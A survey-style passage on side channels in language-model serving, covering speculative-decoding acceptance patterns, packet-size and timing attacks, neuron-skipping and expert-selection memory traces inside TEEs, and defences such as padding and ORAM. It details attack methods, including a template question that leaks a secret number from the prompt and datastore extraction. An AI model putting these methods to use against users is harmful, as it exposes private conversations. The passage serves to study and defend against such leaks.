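An ordinary decode pass produces one token, but the model can check several proposed tokens in almost the same time by processing them together, as it does with prompt tokens during prefill. In speculative decoding, a drafter that takes little compute, often a much smaller model, proposes the next *g* tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, gave a rule for this check that leaves the answer's probabilities unchanged. Let *q* be the probability that the drafter gave a proposed token and *p* the probability that the main model gives it. Starting with the first token, the server accepts each one with probability

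min(1, p/q).

At the first rejection, the server discards the remaining draft tokens and draws a replacement from the vocabulary with probability proportional to max(0, p − q). If the server accepts all *g* draft tokens, it draws one extra token from the same pass. Each step therefore produces between 1 and *g* + 1 tokens.

Suppose the next token can only be "yes" or "no". The drafter gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and the main model gives it 30%. The server drafts "yes" 60% of the time and accepts it in half of those cases. It drafts "no" 40% of the time and always accepts it. In the remaining 30% of cases, it rejects "yes" and replaces it with "no". The result is "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70% of the time, the same as if the main model had worked alone.

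Now suppose every drafted token has the same chance *a* of surviving, independently of the others. The first *k* drafts all survive with probability a^k, so the expected number of tokens per step is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a).

With g = 4 and a = 0.8, this gives about 3.36 tokens. An acceptance rate of 0.8 is realistic but rather high. *Accelerating PayPal's Commerce Agent with Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites measured rates of 0.53 to 0.82 for T5-XXL, the 11-billion-parameter model that Leviathan and colleagues used.

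In this example, the probabilities of getting one to five tokens in a step are 20%, 16%, 12.8%, 10.2% and 41.0%. Their entropy, about 2.13 bits, is the most that one count can reveal about the text. A 300-token answer takes about 89 steps, so its counts could reveal up to about 190 bits, while identifying one question out of 50 takes fewer than six bits.

The counts leak information about the text because, in practice, acceptance rates depend on what the model is writing. If acceptance were constant and independent of the text, the counts would be random noise.

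### Why the counts depend on the text

A small model can often finish a stock phrase as well as a large one, but it is less likely to correctly predict a rare symptom or the result of a calculation. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (2025) therefore defines a separate acceptance rate for each preceding text.

*Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports acceptance rates for a drafter with one billion parameters and a main model with seven billion. The average rate ranged only from 51.8% for mathematics to 56.5% for chat, but the standard deviation within each subject was about 45 percentage points. An observer would learn little about the subject from the average rate, but the order of easy and hard tokens can be distinctive.

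This order appears in the acceptance pattern, the sequence of how many drafted tokens survive each check. If the server always picks the most likely token, the same prompt should produce the same pattern every time, apart from rounding. An attacker can record the patterns for likely questions and compare them with the pattern of a stranger's answer. (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, exploit the same dependence on the text to slow a service down, not to learn its users' secrets.)

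### Identifying a question from its answer

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tested this kind of attack on 50 medical questions, such as "What causes Shingles?". The attacker sees only encrypted packets. The server sends the tokens from each step together, so a step that produces more tokens usually makes a larger packet. The attacker asks each question up to 30 times and trains a classifier on the packet sizes, then uses it to guess which of the 50 questions a victim asked.

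The table gives its accuracy at three temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks tokens, so repeated answers differ more at higher temperatures. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

| Method | Source of the drafted tokens | Main model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | A datastore of earlier conversations | Vicuna 7B | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |
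| BiLD | A smaller model, TinyLlama 1.1B | Llama 2 7B | 95.2% | 77.6% | 63.6% |
| LADE | Short sequences the main model generated earlier | TinyLlama 1.1B | 91.6% | 70.8% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Predictions from the main model's internal features | Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 44.8% | 24.0% |

The figures for the first three methods appear to be the better results from two experiments. Accuracy remained high in the experiment where all the questions began "What are the symptoms of", so the attack doesn't depend on differences in how the questions begin. The EAGLE result comes from a vLLM server in the cloud, more than 1,500 miles from the user.

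These accuracies all depend on the attacker knowing the exact list of questions. When Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase the victims' questions, accuracy fell to at most 18.8% for LADE, 20% for BiLD and 40% for REST. They also trained the classifier on a separate list of 50 common diseases and counted a guess as right if its symptoms resembled those of the true disease. Guesses were right in 23 to 25% of cases for LADE and BiLD and 35 to 36% for REST, compared with 6% for random guesses from the list. Both lists include the symptoms of the common cold, but this overlap is too small to explain the results.

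So the pattern carries information about a question's meaning, even if the attacker hasn't seen the question before. But every victim in these tests asked about a disease. Most questions in a general chatbot's traffic would match nothing on the attacker's list, and the published accuracies don't show how many false alarms this would cause.

### Extracting a drafter's datastore

The same counts can reveal the drafter's data to an ordinary user. REST searches its datastore for the text generated so far and proposes the tokens that followed it there. If several tokens arrive together, the drafted ones must come from the datastore.

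Wei and colleagues filled a datastore with 120,000 conversations and prompted the model to write text likely to match them. Asking for random paragraphs revealed 70,000 distinct sequences in three hours. Asking the model to continue sequences they had already found revealed the most, with 35,000 in the first 20 minutes and 200,000 in three hours.

This is a serious leak for a company that fills the datastore with customers' conversations, but the main model also has to accept the drafted tokens, a limit that Wei and colleagues don't discuss. The model would rarely accept a random card number from the datastore, because it would give the number almost no probability unless the number was already in the prompt. The attack mainly confirms that the datastore contains phrases the model might write anyway. Using only public data in the datastore, as Wei and colleagues recommend, avoids the problem.

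### Timing attacks

Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used the delays between packets instead of their sizes. Their attacks work against several methods that generate easy text faster, including speculative decoding. On open-source systems, an observer could tell medical conversations from programming ones with 89.5 to 99.8% accuracy after ten messages.

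They also found large timing differences in commercial models. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as hard ones. On the ChatGPT website, a classifier could tell medical questions from programming ones with about 80% accuracy after one message. About half the time, it identified which of ten languages the user was writing in. The website tests used packet sizes as well as timing, so they don't show how much timing alone reveals.

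Carlini and Nasr claim only that a passive observer can learn limited information, such as the topic. Wei and colleagues identified specific questions, but only from a known list. When they tried the timing method on their own 50 questions, it was at most 14.4% accurate, compared with 77.6% for packet sizes. Timing is noisier because other traffic delays packets but doesn't change their size.

An attacker who can add text to the user's prompt can learn much more. Suppose a company builds a research tool on another company's model, and the tool keeps the user's input on the user's device. The tool's maker can't read the prompt or the answer, but it controls the template around the user's input and can time the replies. In Carlini and Nasr's test, the prompt contained a secret number, and the attacker added a question such as "When looking at that number, is X the initial digit? Yes or no?".

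The small drafter always answered "no", while the main model was usually right. If the correct answer was "yes", the main model rejected the draft, and the next token took longer to arrive. From this timing, the attacker could tell whether the guess was right with 97.2% accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter main model and 99.3% for a 70-billion-parameter one. A simpler wording gave only 56.2%, but GPT-4o rephrased it repeatedly until one version confused the drafter without confusing the main model. The attacker can repeat the process for the other digits, provided the user's device keeps sending the same secret.

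### Token lengths

Packet sizes can leak text even if the server generates one token at a time. Encryption on the web usually adds a constant number of bytes to a message, so if each packet holds one token, its size reveals the token's length in characters. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky showed in 2024 that a language model can turn a sequence of these lengths into a plausible answer. Wei and colleagues report that this attack reconstructed about 27% of answers.

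The acceptance pattern depends on how predictable the tokens are. "Asthma" and "eczema" both have six letters, but one may be much easier to guess in a given sentence. Padding every token to the same length hides its original length but not the number of tokens per packet. When Wei and colleagues did this, their attack still reached an accuracy of about 40 to 50% for LADE and 80% for BiLD at the lowest temperature.

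*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted answers into ten medical or ten legal topics, first using only the number of tokens that arrived together and then also using token lengths.

| Service | Counts only, medical | Counts only, legal | With lengths, medical | With lengths, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's chatbot | 73.3% | 54.5% | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| vLLM with speculative decoding, in a chatbot | 77.7% | 64.9% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
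| GPT-4o through its programming interface | 11.0% | 10.1% | 73.0% | 80.7% |

The token counts of DeepSeek's chatbot leak information because the model uses multi-token prediction, meaning it is trained to predict several tokens ahead. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes how tokens drafted this way go through the same check as any others, so a step again produces between 1 and g + 1 tokens. GPT-4o's counts identified the topic little better than guessing, which would be right about 10% of the time with ten topics. Almost all its packets held exactly two tokens, which may be a deliberate attempt to hide the pattern.

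Most of the risk on commercial services seems to come from packet sizes. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could detect questions about the legality of money laundering among ordinary questions to 28 models. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the rare targets with fewer false alarms, and is 100% for a perfect classifier. The score exceeded 97% for 17 models. For each of those, packet sizes alone were enough to exceed 97%, while timing alone never scored above 78.5%.

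### What a TEE changes

A TEE doesn't change these network signals, because packets still leave the machine with the same sizes and at the same times. The attacks should work just as well against a confidential service, but as of October 2026 nobody appears to have tested speculative decoding inside a TEE. Claims about what the host could observe beyond the network signals are also inferred from how the software works.

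Speculative decoding can make a dense model's memory accesses depend on the text. In ordinary decoding, two answers of the same length take the same number of steps. With speculative decoding, a 300-token answer may take 70 steps if it is easy to predict and 150 if it is hard. Attention still reads every earlier key and value, but when the KV cache grows depends on which draft tokens are accepted.

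On a CPU, the host might be able to infer exactly how many tokens each step produces from where each pass starts writing in the KV cache. Suppose the cache holds entries for 100 tokens, and the server has chosen token 101 but hasn't processed it yet. The drafter proposes tokens 102 to 105, and the main model processes all five tokens together and writes their entries. If the server accepts only the first two drafts, it chooses a new token 104, discards the entries for the old tokens 104 and 105, and starts the next pass at position 104. The starting position has moved from 101 to 104, and the difference of three is the number of tokens the step produced.

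In a model the size of Llama 2 7B, one token's keys in a layer can fill two memory pages, so page tracing could be enough to find the starting position. In Llama 3.1 8B, two tokens' keys fit in one page, and the host might need cache probing to tell them apart. On SEV-SNP, the host could also compare ciphertexts when the server overwrites a discarded entry. In the first layer, a token's value vector depends only on the token, so a repeated ciphertext would suggest that the server had written the discarded token to the same place again.

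On an unprotected CPU server, embedding lookups leak the text more directly than the acceptance pattern does. Both the drafter and the main model look up an embedding row for each drafted token, so the host would see rejected tokens as well as accepted ones. If the provider hid only the main model's lookups, the drafter's would still expose most of the answer. The acceptance pattern becomes the host's best signal only after the provider has protected both embedding tables.

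The duration of each pass would add little information, because checking five tokens takes about the same time however many are accepted. But the host can detect when each pass begins and ends by watching accesses to a page of the main model's weights. This would avoid the network noise that weakened timing in Wei and colleagues' test.

On a confidential GPU, the host can't trace the drafter's weights, the embedding lookups or the discarded cache entries, but it can still see the encrypted transfers between the GPU and the CPU. If the GPU returns only the accepted tokens at four bytes each, a 12-byte message means the step produced three tokens. Always returning five slots would hide this count, but an ordinary detokenizer on the CPU would probably still leak the accepted tokens themselves.

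A drafter that uses retrieval, such as REST, could create another leak on the CPU. Its searches depend on the text generated so far, much like tokenizer lookups. If the datastore stays in CPU memory, the host might be able to follow those searches even when model inference runs on a GPU.

| Signal | Model on the CPU in a TEE | Model on a confidential GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and timing | Shown only outside a TEE; should be unchanged | Shown only outside a TEE; should be unchanged |
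| Embedding lookups for drafted tokens | Expected; would reveal the tokens | Hidden if the GPU does the lookups |
| Position of new cache entries | Expected; would reveal the counts | Not shown to be visible |
| Transfers between CPU and GPU | None | Expected if their size depends on the count |
| Searches in a drafter's datastore | Expected | Expected if the datastore is in CPU memory |

### Defences

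The table shows what the main defences achieve on the network. Without a defence, the corresponding attack on 50 known questions succeeded about 65% of the time for LADE, 49% for BiLD and 100% for REST at a temperature of 0.8.

| Defence | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pad each packet's text to 1,024 bytes | Accuracy falls to 2–4% (Wei and colleagues) | 230 times as many bytes of text |
| Add up to 48 random bytes | 3.6% for LADE, 4.8% for BiLD, 27.2% for REST (Wei and colleagues) | 5 to 8 times as many bytes of text |
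| Send the tokens from 20 steps together | 9.2% for LADE, 11.2% for BiLD, 52% for REST (Wei and colleagues) | Text appears in bursts |
| Send one token every 10 ms | Should remove the timing signal (Carlini and Nasr) | Almost no delay; 50–300% more bandwidth |
| Send one token every 80 ms | Should remove the timing signal (Carlini and Nasr) | 4–13 ms delay per token; under 10% more bandwidth |
| Switch speculative decoding off | No acceptance pattern | Slower or more expensive answers |

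Padding to a fixed size increases traffic by less than the factor of 230 suggests, because that figure ignores the fixed information in each packet. Zhang and colleagues found 102 bytes of it in packets from DeepSeek's chatbot. With those bytes included, padding increases the total about 11-fold. A 300-token answer sent in 89 steps would take about 100 kilobytes, which is negligible on most connections. A service could reduce this by sending token numbers instead of text. In our example, five four-byte slots would hide both the counts and the lengths, though the user's device would have to convert the numbers to text.

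Random padding uses less data but leaks more information. OpenAI and Microsoft adopted it after McDonald and Bar Or reported their attack. On Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini, it reduced the detection score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think current attacks probably can't exploit the remaining leak in practice, but a score that high leaves little margin of safety if attacks improve. Adding fake packets reduced the score on OpenAI's version of the model from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

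Grouping tokens also gives uneven protection. Grouping twenty steps at 3.36 tokens each would release about 67 tokens at once, yet an attacker could still identify half the questions from REST's pattern. Sending five tokens at a time protected most of the models McDonald and Bar Or tested, but the attack's score on GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%.

An application can also undo the provider's defence. Zhang and colleagues built a chatbot on GPT-4o's interface that received tokens in groups but displayed them one at a time. Its traffic to the user exposed each token's length again, and accuracy in identifying the topics of the medical questions rose from 73.0% to 92.0%.

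Sending packets at a fixed rate hides the timing of the decoding steps if all packets are the same size and the server sends a dummy packet whenever no token is ready. The total duration still reveals the answer's length unless the server keeps sending dummy packets after the answer ends. The rate is hard to choose because a low one slows the output and a high one requires more dummy packets. If each step takes 50 milliseconds, ordinary decoding produces 20 tokens a second and speculative decoding about 67 in our example. Sending one token every 80 milliseconds would limit output to 12.5 a second and lose the whole speed-up. A short enough interval preserves the speed-up but requires more dummy packets during difficult passages.

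In a TEE, these network defences must run inside the protected software, and none of them hides memory accesses or GPU transfers from the host. With a confidential GPU, fixed-size transfers could hide the token count for each step, but the host could still estimate the average acceptance rate by comparing the number of steps with the length of the answer. On a CPU, the growth of the KV cache would probably still reveal each step's count.

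Switching off speculative decoding removes the acceptance pattern for both the host and the network observer. The provider would lose the speed-up, which Leviathan and colleagues measured at two- to threefold for T5-XXL. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that, at an acceptance rate of 80% and a fixed cost per token, speculative decoding raises throughput by 66% for Llama 3 70B and doubles it for Llama 3.1 405B. Turning it off would therefore reduce throughput by about 40% for the smaller model and by half for the larger one. The provider would still need padding, because token lengths leak even without speculative decoding.

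## Skipped neurons and selected experts

Even without speculative decoding, a server's memory accesses can depend on the text if the server skips part of the model to save time. Some serving programs skip neurons that would contribute nothing to the current token. Many recent models divide their feed-forward layers into "experts" and use only a few for each token. In both cases, the text determines which weights the server reads. Jo and colleagues used skipped neurons to recover prompts and answers from a TDX guest, while the attacks on experts described below ran outside a TEE.

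### Why skipping a neuron leaves a trace

The second matrix of a feed-forward layer contains a block of weights w(i) for each neuron *i*. If a(i) is the neuron's activation, meaning its output for the current token, the layer computes

output = Σ a(i) · w(i), summed over all neurons i.

A neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the server can skip the multiplication and never read w(i). This saves a lot of work in models with high activation sparsity, where most activations are zero. In the models Jo and colleagues tested that use ReLU or its square, a neuron was active for only 1.48 to 25.65% of tokens on average. Skipping can make inference up to twice as fast, but an observer who sees which weights the server reads can tell which neurons the token activated.

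In Llama 2 7B, w(i) takes up 8,192 bytes, the same as a row of the embedding table. A block of that size covers at least one whole 4,096-byte page wherever it starts. The host can therefore watch a page that belongs to one neuron alone, and doesn't need the finer resolution of cache probing.

Smaller blocks can make it harder for the host to tell neurons apart. In Gemma 7B, each neuron's block is 6,144 bytes, so two neurons fill three pages. If the first block starts at a page boundary, each neuron has one page to itself and they share the middle one. Jo and colleagues used 16-bit weights. If a provider compressed Llama 2 7B to four bits per weight, two neurons would fit in one page, and a page fault would show only that at least one of them was active.

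### Recovering text from a TDX guest

Jo and colleagues attacked PowerInfer, a serving program based on llama.cpp that skips inactive neurons. PowerInfer ran in a TDX guest with 16 virtual processor cores. The attacker controlled the host and had a copy of the model's weights. Jo and colleagues assumed that the service already hid its embedding lookups, so computing embeddings instead of looking them up would not stop this attack.

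The host uses page allocations and disk reads to locate the weights, then traces page faults while the model runs. Because watching every neuron would slow the guest too much, the host watches at most 100 neurons, all in the first layer, where the activations depend most directly on the token.

The choice of neurons matters a great deal. A neuron that is active with probability *p* reveals at most

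H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. That is one bit if the neuron is active half the time, but only 0.11 bits if it is active for 1.48% of tokens. Two neurons that always fire together also reveal no more than one of them alone. The attacker therefore starts with the most informative neuron and keeps adding whichever one contributes the most new information, judged on about 135,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. At least 15 neurons are needed to give each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens its own pattern, since 15 ones and zeros allow 32,768 combinations.

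The host has to block the weight pages again before each new token. To time this without single-stepping, it also blocks two code pages that every thread runs for each token. The threads' arrival at this code marks the end of a token, and the host then blocks the weight pages again. It holds the faster threads there until the others arrive, so that none starts the next token early. This also separates a prompt's tokens during prefill.

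The result is a string of ones and zeros for each token, which the attacker converts to text from left to right:

1. The attacker runs its own copy of the model on the text recovered so far and ranks the vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next.
2. It runs the first layer on each candidate in that order and notes which of the watched neurons are active.
3. It accepts the first candidate whose pattern matches the observed one, then moves on to the next position.

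Jo and colleagues tested five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters on five collections of text, including airline reviews, medical questions and court cases. They measured accuracy with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short token sequences two texts share. With 100 neurons, the score was above 0.95 for every model on every collection.

Watching up to 100 neurons slowed inference by 3.7 to 7.2%, while watching the whole first layer slowed it by 33 to 114%. For Gemma 7B, the host handled about 82 page faults per token instead of 12,320. A user would probably not notice a slowdown of a few per cent. However, these timings all come from one airline review with a 30-token answer.

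The well-chosen neurons probably supplied most of the information, although the attacker could in principle have guessed much of the text with a language model, as in the tokenizer attack. When Jo and colleagues instead chose 100 neurons of OPT-6.7b at random, the score stayed below 0.1, even though the attacker had the same language model to guess with.

When the attacker watches too few neurons, several tokens share a pattern and the attacker has to guess the most likely one. With 40 neurons, the attack on OPT-6.7b recovered "19 April 1984" as "19 April 2001". With 30 neurons on another model, it recovered "November" as "September". Such errors are hard to spot because the wrong text reads as naturally as the right text, and they tend to affect the details an attacker most wants, such as dates and names.

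### How far the result extends

Two further tests restricted what the attacker knew or could see. In the first, the service had adapted an open model with a secret LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights), and the attacker had only the original model. In the second, the server kept the most frequently active half of each layer's neurons on a GPU, so the host could watch only the other half. The table gives BLEU scores for the airline reviews.

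| Model | Activation function | Secret adapter | Busier half on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7b | ReLU | 0.91 with 400 neurons | 0.03 with 400 neurons |
| Nemotron-3 8B | ReLU squared | At least 0.98 with 200 | 0.90 with 400 |
| ReluLLaMA 7B | ReLU, added by retraining | At least 0.98 with 200 | 1.00 with 50 |
| Llama 2 7B | SwiGLU, with small values set to zero | At least 0.98 with 200 | 1.00 with 50 |
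| Gemma 7B | GeGLU, with small values set to zero | At least 0.98 with 200 | 1.00 with 50 |

Recovery dropped sharply for OPT-6.7b because its less active neurons hardly ever fire, so watching them reveals almost nothing. A provider shouldn't rely on this division of work for protection, since it gave none for three of the five models.

The activation functions in Llama 2 and Gemma rarely produce an exact zero, so a server would normally have almost no neurons to skip. Jo and colleagues modified PowerInfer to set the smaller half of each layer's activations to zero. Each neuron was then active for roughly half the tokens, which is close to the rate that reveals the most. The high scores for these two models therefore apply to services that use similar thresholding, not to every service that runs them on a CPU.

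The adapter test covers only light fine-tuning. The adapters were small, changed only the attention layers, and were trained for writing personalised news headlines, so first-layer activations probably changed little. More extensive retraining might make the original weights less useful to the attacker, and the attack in this form would not work if the provider used an entirely different model and kept it secret. Jo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could first identify or copy the model with other techniques, but they leave this to future work.

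Jo and colleagues also disabled PowerInfer's predictor, which predicts which neurons will be active before they are computed, so that the program can skip weights in the layer's first matrix too. They disabled it because it reduces accuracy and isn't available for some of the models. With the predictor on, the page faults would reveal which neurons it predicted to be active. An attacker with a copy of the predictor could probably reproduce those predictions, but this would need a separate test.

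Finally, each user had a dedicated virtual machine. A shared server might process tokens from several conversations together and read a neuron's weights once for all of them. The host would then see a mixture of several users' patterns, which could be much harder to separate.

The attack is the clearest demonstration that the model's own calculations can expose text inside a TEE, even if the service protects the lookups around them. But it applies only to the fairly narrow group of services that run at least part of a sparse model on the CPU and skip its inactive neurons.

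### Detecting zeros in encrypted memory

On AMD's SEV-SNP, the host may be able to see inactive neurons even if the server skips none of them. *Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the ciphertext side channel so that the host can recognise zeros in a guest's encrypted memory.

Because the ciphertext also depends on the physical address, the host can't normally compare one page with another. However, it can have AMD's firmware move a guest's page to a new location, an operation intended for managing memory. Yan and colleagues moved thousands of pages in turn to the same location, so the firmware encrypted them all for the same addresses and the host could compare their ciphertexts.

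Zero is by far the most common content of memory, so the most frequent ciphertext in each 16-byte block had to be encrypted zeros. Sampling 4,096 pages took about eight seconds. The host could then move any page to the same location and see which of its blocks contained only zeros. Moving a page there and back took about two milliseconds.

Yan and colleagues applied this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that uses ReLU, running in PowerInfer. PowerInfer stores 13,824 activations per token in each layer, at four bytes each. Each 16-byte block therefore holds four activations, and the host can tell only whether all four are zero. The host gets 3,456 bits per layer for each token.

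They tested whether this blurred pattern reveals the place name in a question about a place's latitude and longitude. They trained a linear regression on 31,668 place names and tested it on 7,917 others. At 60% of the model's depth, the regression explained about 80% of the variation in the coordinates. In an earlier study, predictions from a model's full internal state explained 89.6%. For each place tested, an average of 13% of places had predicted positions closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, compared with 50% for random guessing. The predictions were usually on the right continent, but they were far too imprecise to recover the question.

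The evidence for a leak inside a TEE is mixed. Yan and colleagues carried out the page-moving attack on a real SEV-SNP server and used it to steal data from other software. For the language model, they recorded the activations directly and grouped them in fours to imitate what the host would see. They showed separately that a host can detect zeros and that the zeros reveal something about the prompt, but they did not try to recover the prompt's wording. Jo and colleagues needed only 100 neurons to do so, so 3,456 grouped values per layer might well be enough, but this is an inference.

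The two attacks also need different fixes. Jo and colleagues' attack fails if the server reads every neuron's weights. That wouldn't stop Yan and colleagues' method, because a model with ReLU still writes zeros into its activation buffer before multiplying the activations by the weights.

AMD's ciphertext hiding would block the method, but when Yan and colleagues surveyed Amazon, Microsoft and Google in 2025, none let customers turn it on. AMD confirmed the problem and planned an update. TDX has a similar command for moving pages, but the host's software can't read the ciphertext afterwards.

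### How a model selects experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces a large feed-forward part with many smaller ones, the experts. A small component called the router gives each expert a score for the current token and selects the *k* experts with the highest scores. If *u* is the token's vector, the layer computes

output = u + Σ g(i) · e(i,u), summed over the k selected experts,

where e(i,u) is the result of expert *i* and the factors g(i), which come from the scores, add up to one.

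*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 64 experts in each of 26 layers and selects six per token. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so one layer's selection could reveal up to 26 bits, more than enough to identify a token. The real figure is lower, as with sparse attention, but an attacker has 26 layers to observe.

An operator can turn off neuron skipping, but this slows inference. Expert selection is part of the model. The server could run all the experts for every token and discard the unwanted results without changing the answers, but this would remove most of the saving in computation that makes the design attractive. Experts are also easy to observe because they are large. Each one in DeepSeek-V2-Lite has 8.65 million parameters, which at two bytes each fill more than 4,000 memory pages.

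During decode, an observer can see which experts each token used. During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert and runs the experts in turn, so the observer sees only each expert's load, the number of tokens it received. A 50-token prompt produces 300 assignments in each layer, but the loads don't show which tokens went to which expert.

### Recovering text from experts outside a TEE

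Ding and colleagues tested both signals without a TEE, on a computer with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. Their attacker was a program or another customer on the same machine, not a malicious host.

When the model ran on the CPU, the attacker shared a core with it and used cache activity to time each expert. Experts with more tokens took longer, and the estimated loads correlated with the true loads at 0.90. During decode, the attacker had the operating system move one page of each expert out of memory, then timed a read of each page after the model had processed a token. A fast read meant that the page was already back in memory because the model had used that expert. This method correctly identified 99.2% of the active experts.

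On the GPU, NVIDIA's performance counters showed how many threads each expert used, and these counts had a correlation of 0.993 with the true loads. The attacker identified the experts used during decode with 94.3% accuracy by timing address translations. Neighbouring experts shared some translations, which caused some of the errors.

Ding and colleagues then trained classifiers on 8,000 examples to infer which of 116 illnesses a prompt mentioned. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy when the researchers recorded the expert loads directly. Random guessing would be right 0.86% of the time.

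| Model | Experts per layer | Free text, about 50 tokens | Free text, about 150 tokens | Known template, about 50 tokens | Unfamiliar template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 56.5% | 68.8% | 99.9% | 95.4% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 74.4% | 94.5% | 100% | 96.8% |
| TinyMixtral | 4 | 9.5% | 8.2% | 47.3% | 16.6% |

TinyMixtral leaks much less because it picks two of only four experts, which allows six possible selections per layer. Templates help the attacker because prompts that share a template differ mainly in the private details. Ding and colleagues reached 99.8% accuracy on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with the actual side channels on both CPU and GPU, but that figure applies only to short prompts with a known template. The free-text results are a better guide to ordinary conversation, though a language model wrote those prompts too.

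The attack on answers is more worrying because it recovers individual tokens. It identified 92.8% of them on the CPU and 82.5% on the GPU. Many errors replaced a word with a similar one, such as "home mouse" for "house mouse". But the recovered text gave the year of an invention as 1989 instead of 1999, so substituting a similar token can still introduce a factual error.

Accuracy also depended on training the classifier on similar text. A classifier trained only on medical answers recovered 67.8% of the tokens in a general collection, while one trained on all three collections recovered 92.6%. The attacks on decode became less accurate when other customers ran the same model at the same time, because their requests also used the shared pages or translations.

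### Experts inside a TEE

Ding and colleagues' methods don't carry over directly to confidential hardware. Like Flush+Reload, the paging attack needs memory that the attacker and the victim share, and the GPU attack on prompts relies on profiling tools that confidential mode turns off.

A malicious host wouldn't need these methods if the model ran on the CPU. It could block one page of each expert and record which pages the guest used. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, that means watching 1,664 pages and handling about 156 weight-page faults per generated token, plus a few to mark where each token ends. Jo and colleagues' attack caused about 108 faults per token on ReluLLaMA with only a small slowdown, so the overhead seems manageable. This attack is inferred from the design and still needs to be demonstrated, but it requires no new way of observing memory.

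Running every expert on a confidential GPU should hide the selection from the host. The protection would be weaker if the model didn't fit on the GPU and the server kept some experts in CPU memory, fetching them when a token needed them. The host could then trace the CPU's reads to learn which expert the GPU had requested, as with swapped cache blocks.

### Learning a prompt from a shared batch

An attacker may not need to observe memory at all if one customer's tokens affect which experts process another's. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, exploited this in a design called expert-choice routing, where each expert selects tokens from the whole batch instead of each token selecting experts. With *N* experts and a batch of *B* sequences of *L* tokens, each expert accepts

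K = B · L · γ / N

tokens, where γ is the average number of experts per token. An expert ignores any tokens beyond its limit *K*. If two tokens have the same score and only one place is left, the token that comes first in the batch gets it.

Suppose the attacker knows that a victim's prompt begins with "no" and guesses that the next letter is "t". The attacker puts the request "not" in the same batch and adds other text that fills all but one of an expert's places. If the guess is right, the two requests produce identical vectors at the letter "t", and the expert scores them equally. The attacker runs the batch twice, with the two requests in opposite orders. The attacker's "t" gets the last place only when the attacker's request comes first, so the output the attacker receives depends on the order. If the guess is wrong, the scores normally differ, and the order makes no difference.

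Yona and colleagues recovered 996 of the 1,000 most common English words this way, and 4,833 of their 4,838 letters. Each letter took about 100 requests on average. An attacker who already had a guess for the entire prompt could confirm it with two requests.

The experiment was far from a real service. It used only the first two blocks of the Mixtral model, with a replacement router whose weights were rounded to produce ties, and it considered only lowercase letters and spaces as guesses. The attacker had the model's weights, controlled the order of the batch, and could have the victim's prompt processed again for every guess. The attacker also had to work out from the output scores which experts had processed its tokens. With *D* layers of *N* experts each, there are up to 2^(D·N) combinations to check. Two layers of eight experts give 65,536, but 32 such layers would give 2²⁵⁶, which is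 too many to check, so this method would not work on a full-sized model.

The attack didn't involve a TEE, and memory encryption wouldn't block it, because the attacker gets the information from the reply to its own request. A malicious host could influence which requests arrive together and in what order, which would be difficult for an ordinary customer. The host should still struggle to repeat the victim's request, because a properly encrypted connection rejects copies of old messages. A server can remove this particular leak by giving every expert enough capacity for all the tokens sent to it, so that customers never compete for a place.

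## Defences for the whole system and what they cost

A provider can fix many leaks where they occur, for example with an oblivious tokenizer, a separate cache for each user or padded packets. Other measures protect several stages of inference at once. Running the model in a TEE now adds fairly little overhead, but these measures add to it.

### The cost of confidential inference

Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 in a TDX guest on one processor socket and measured a throughput loss of 5.51 to 10.68% compared with an ordinary machine. Much of this loss comes from virtualisation, since throughput under TDX was only 3.02 to 7.01% lower than in an unprotected virtual machine. With two sockets, the loss rose to 12.11 to 23.81%, partly because the hardware encrypts all data passing between them. The 70-billion-parameter model needs two sockets, and it took more than 200 milliseconds per token,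 which is slower than most people read.

Confidential GPUs can lose even less speed. On NVIDIA's B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of about 1.5% with four GPUs and 3% with eight. Encrypting the traffic between GPUs accounts for much of that loss. A single GPU lost less than 1% when the software recorded each decode step as one CUDA graph and included patches for confidential mode. With the standard version of the same software, which launched kernels one by one, the loss was 35 to 39%. A badly configured server can therefore lose far more speed than the encryption requires.

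These figures don't include any protection against side channels.

### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which table entry a program uses by reading extra entries and moving data after each access. It guarantees that an observer can't tell apart any two access sequences of the same length, but the observer can still count the accesses.

A common type stores *N* entries in a binary tree with *N* leaves. Each node of the tree is a bucket with room for a few entries, say four. A table called the position map assigns every entry to a random leaf, and the entry is always somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf. To read an entry, the program:

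1. looks up the entry's leaf in the position map;
2. reads every bucket on the path into a small temporary store, the stash;
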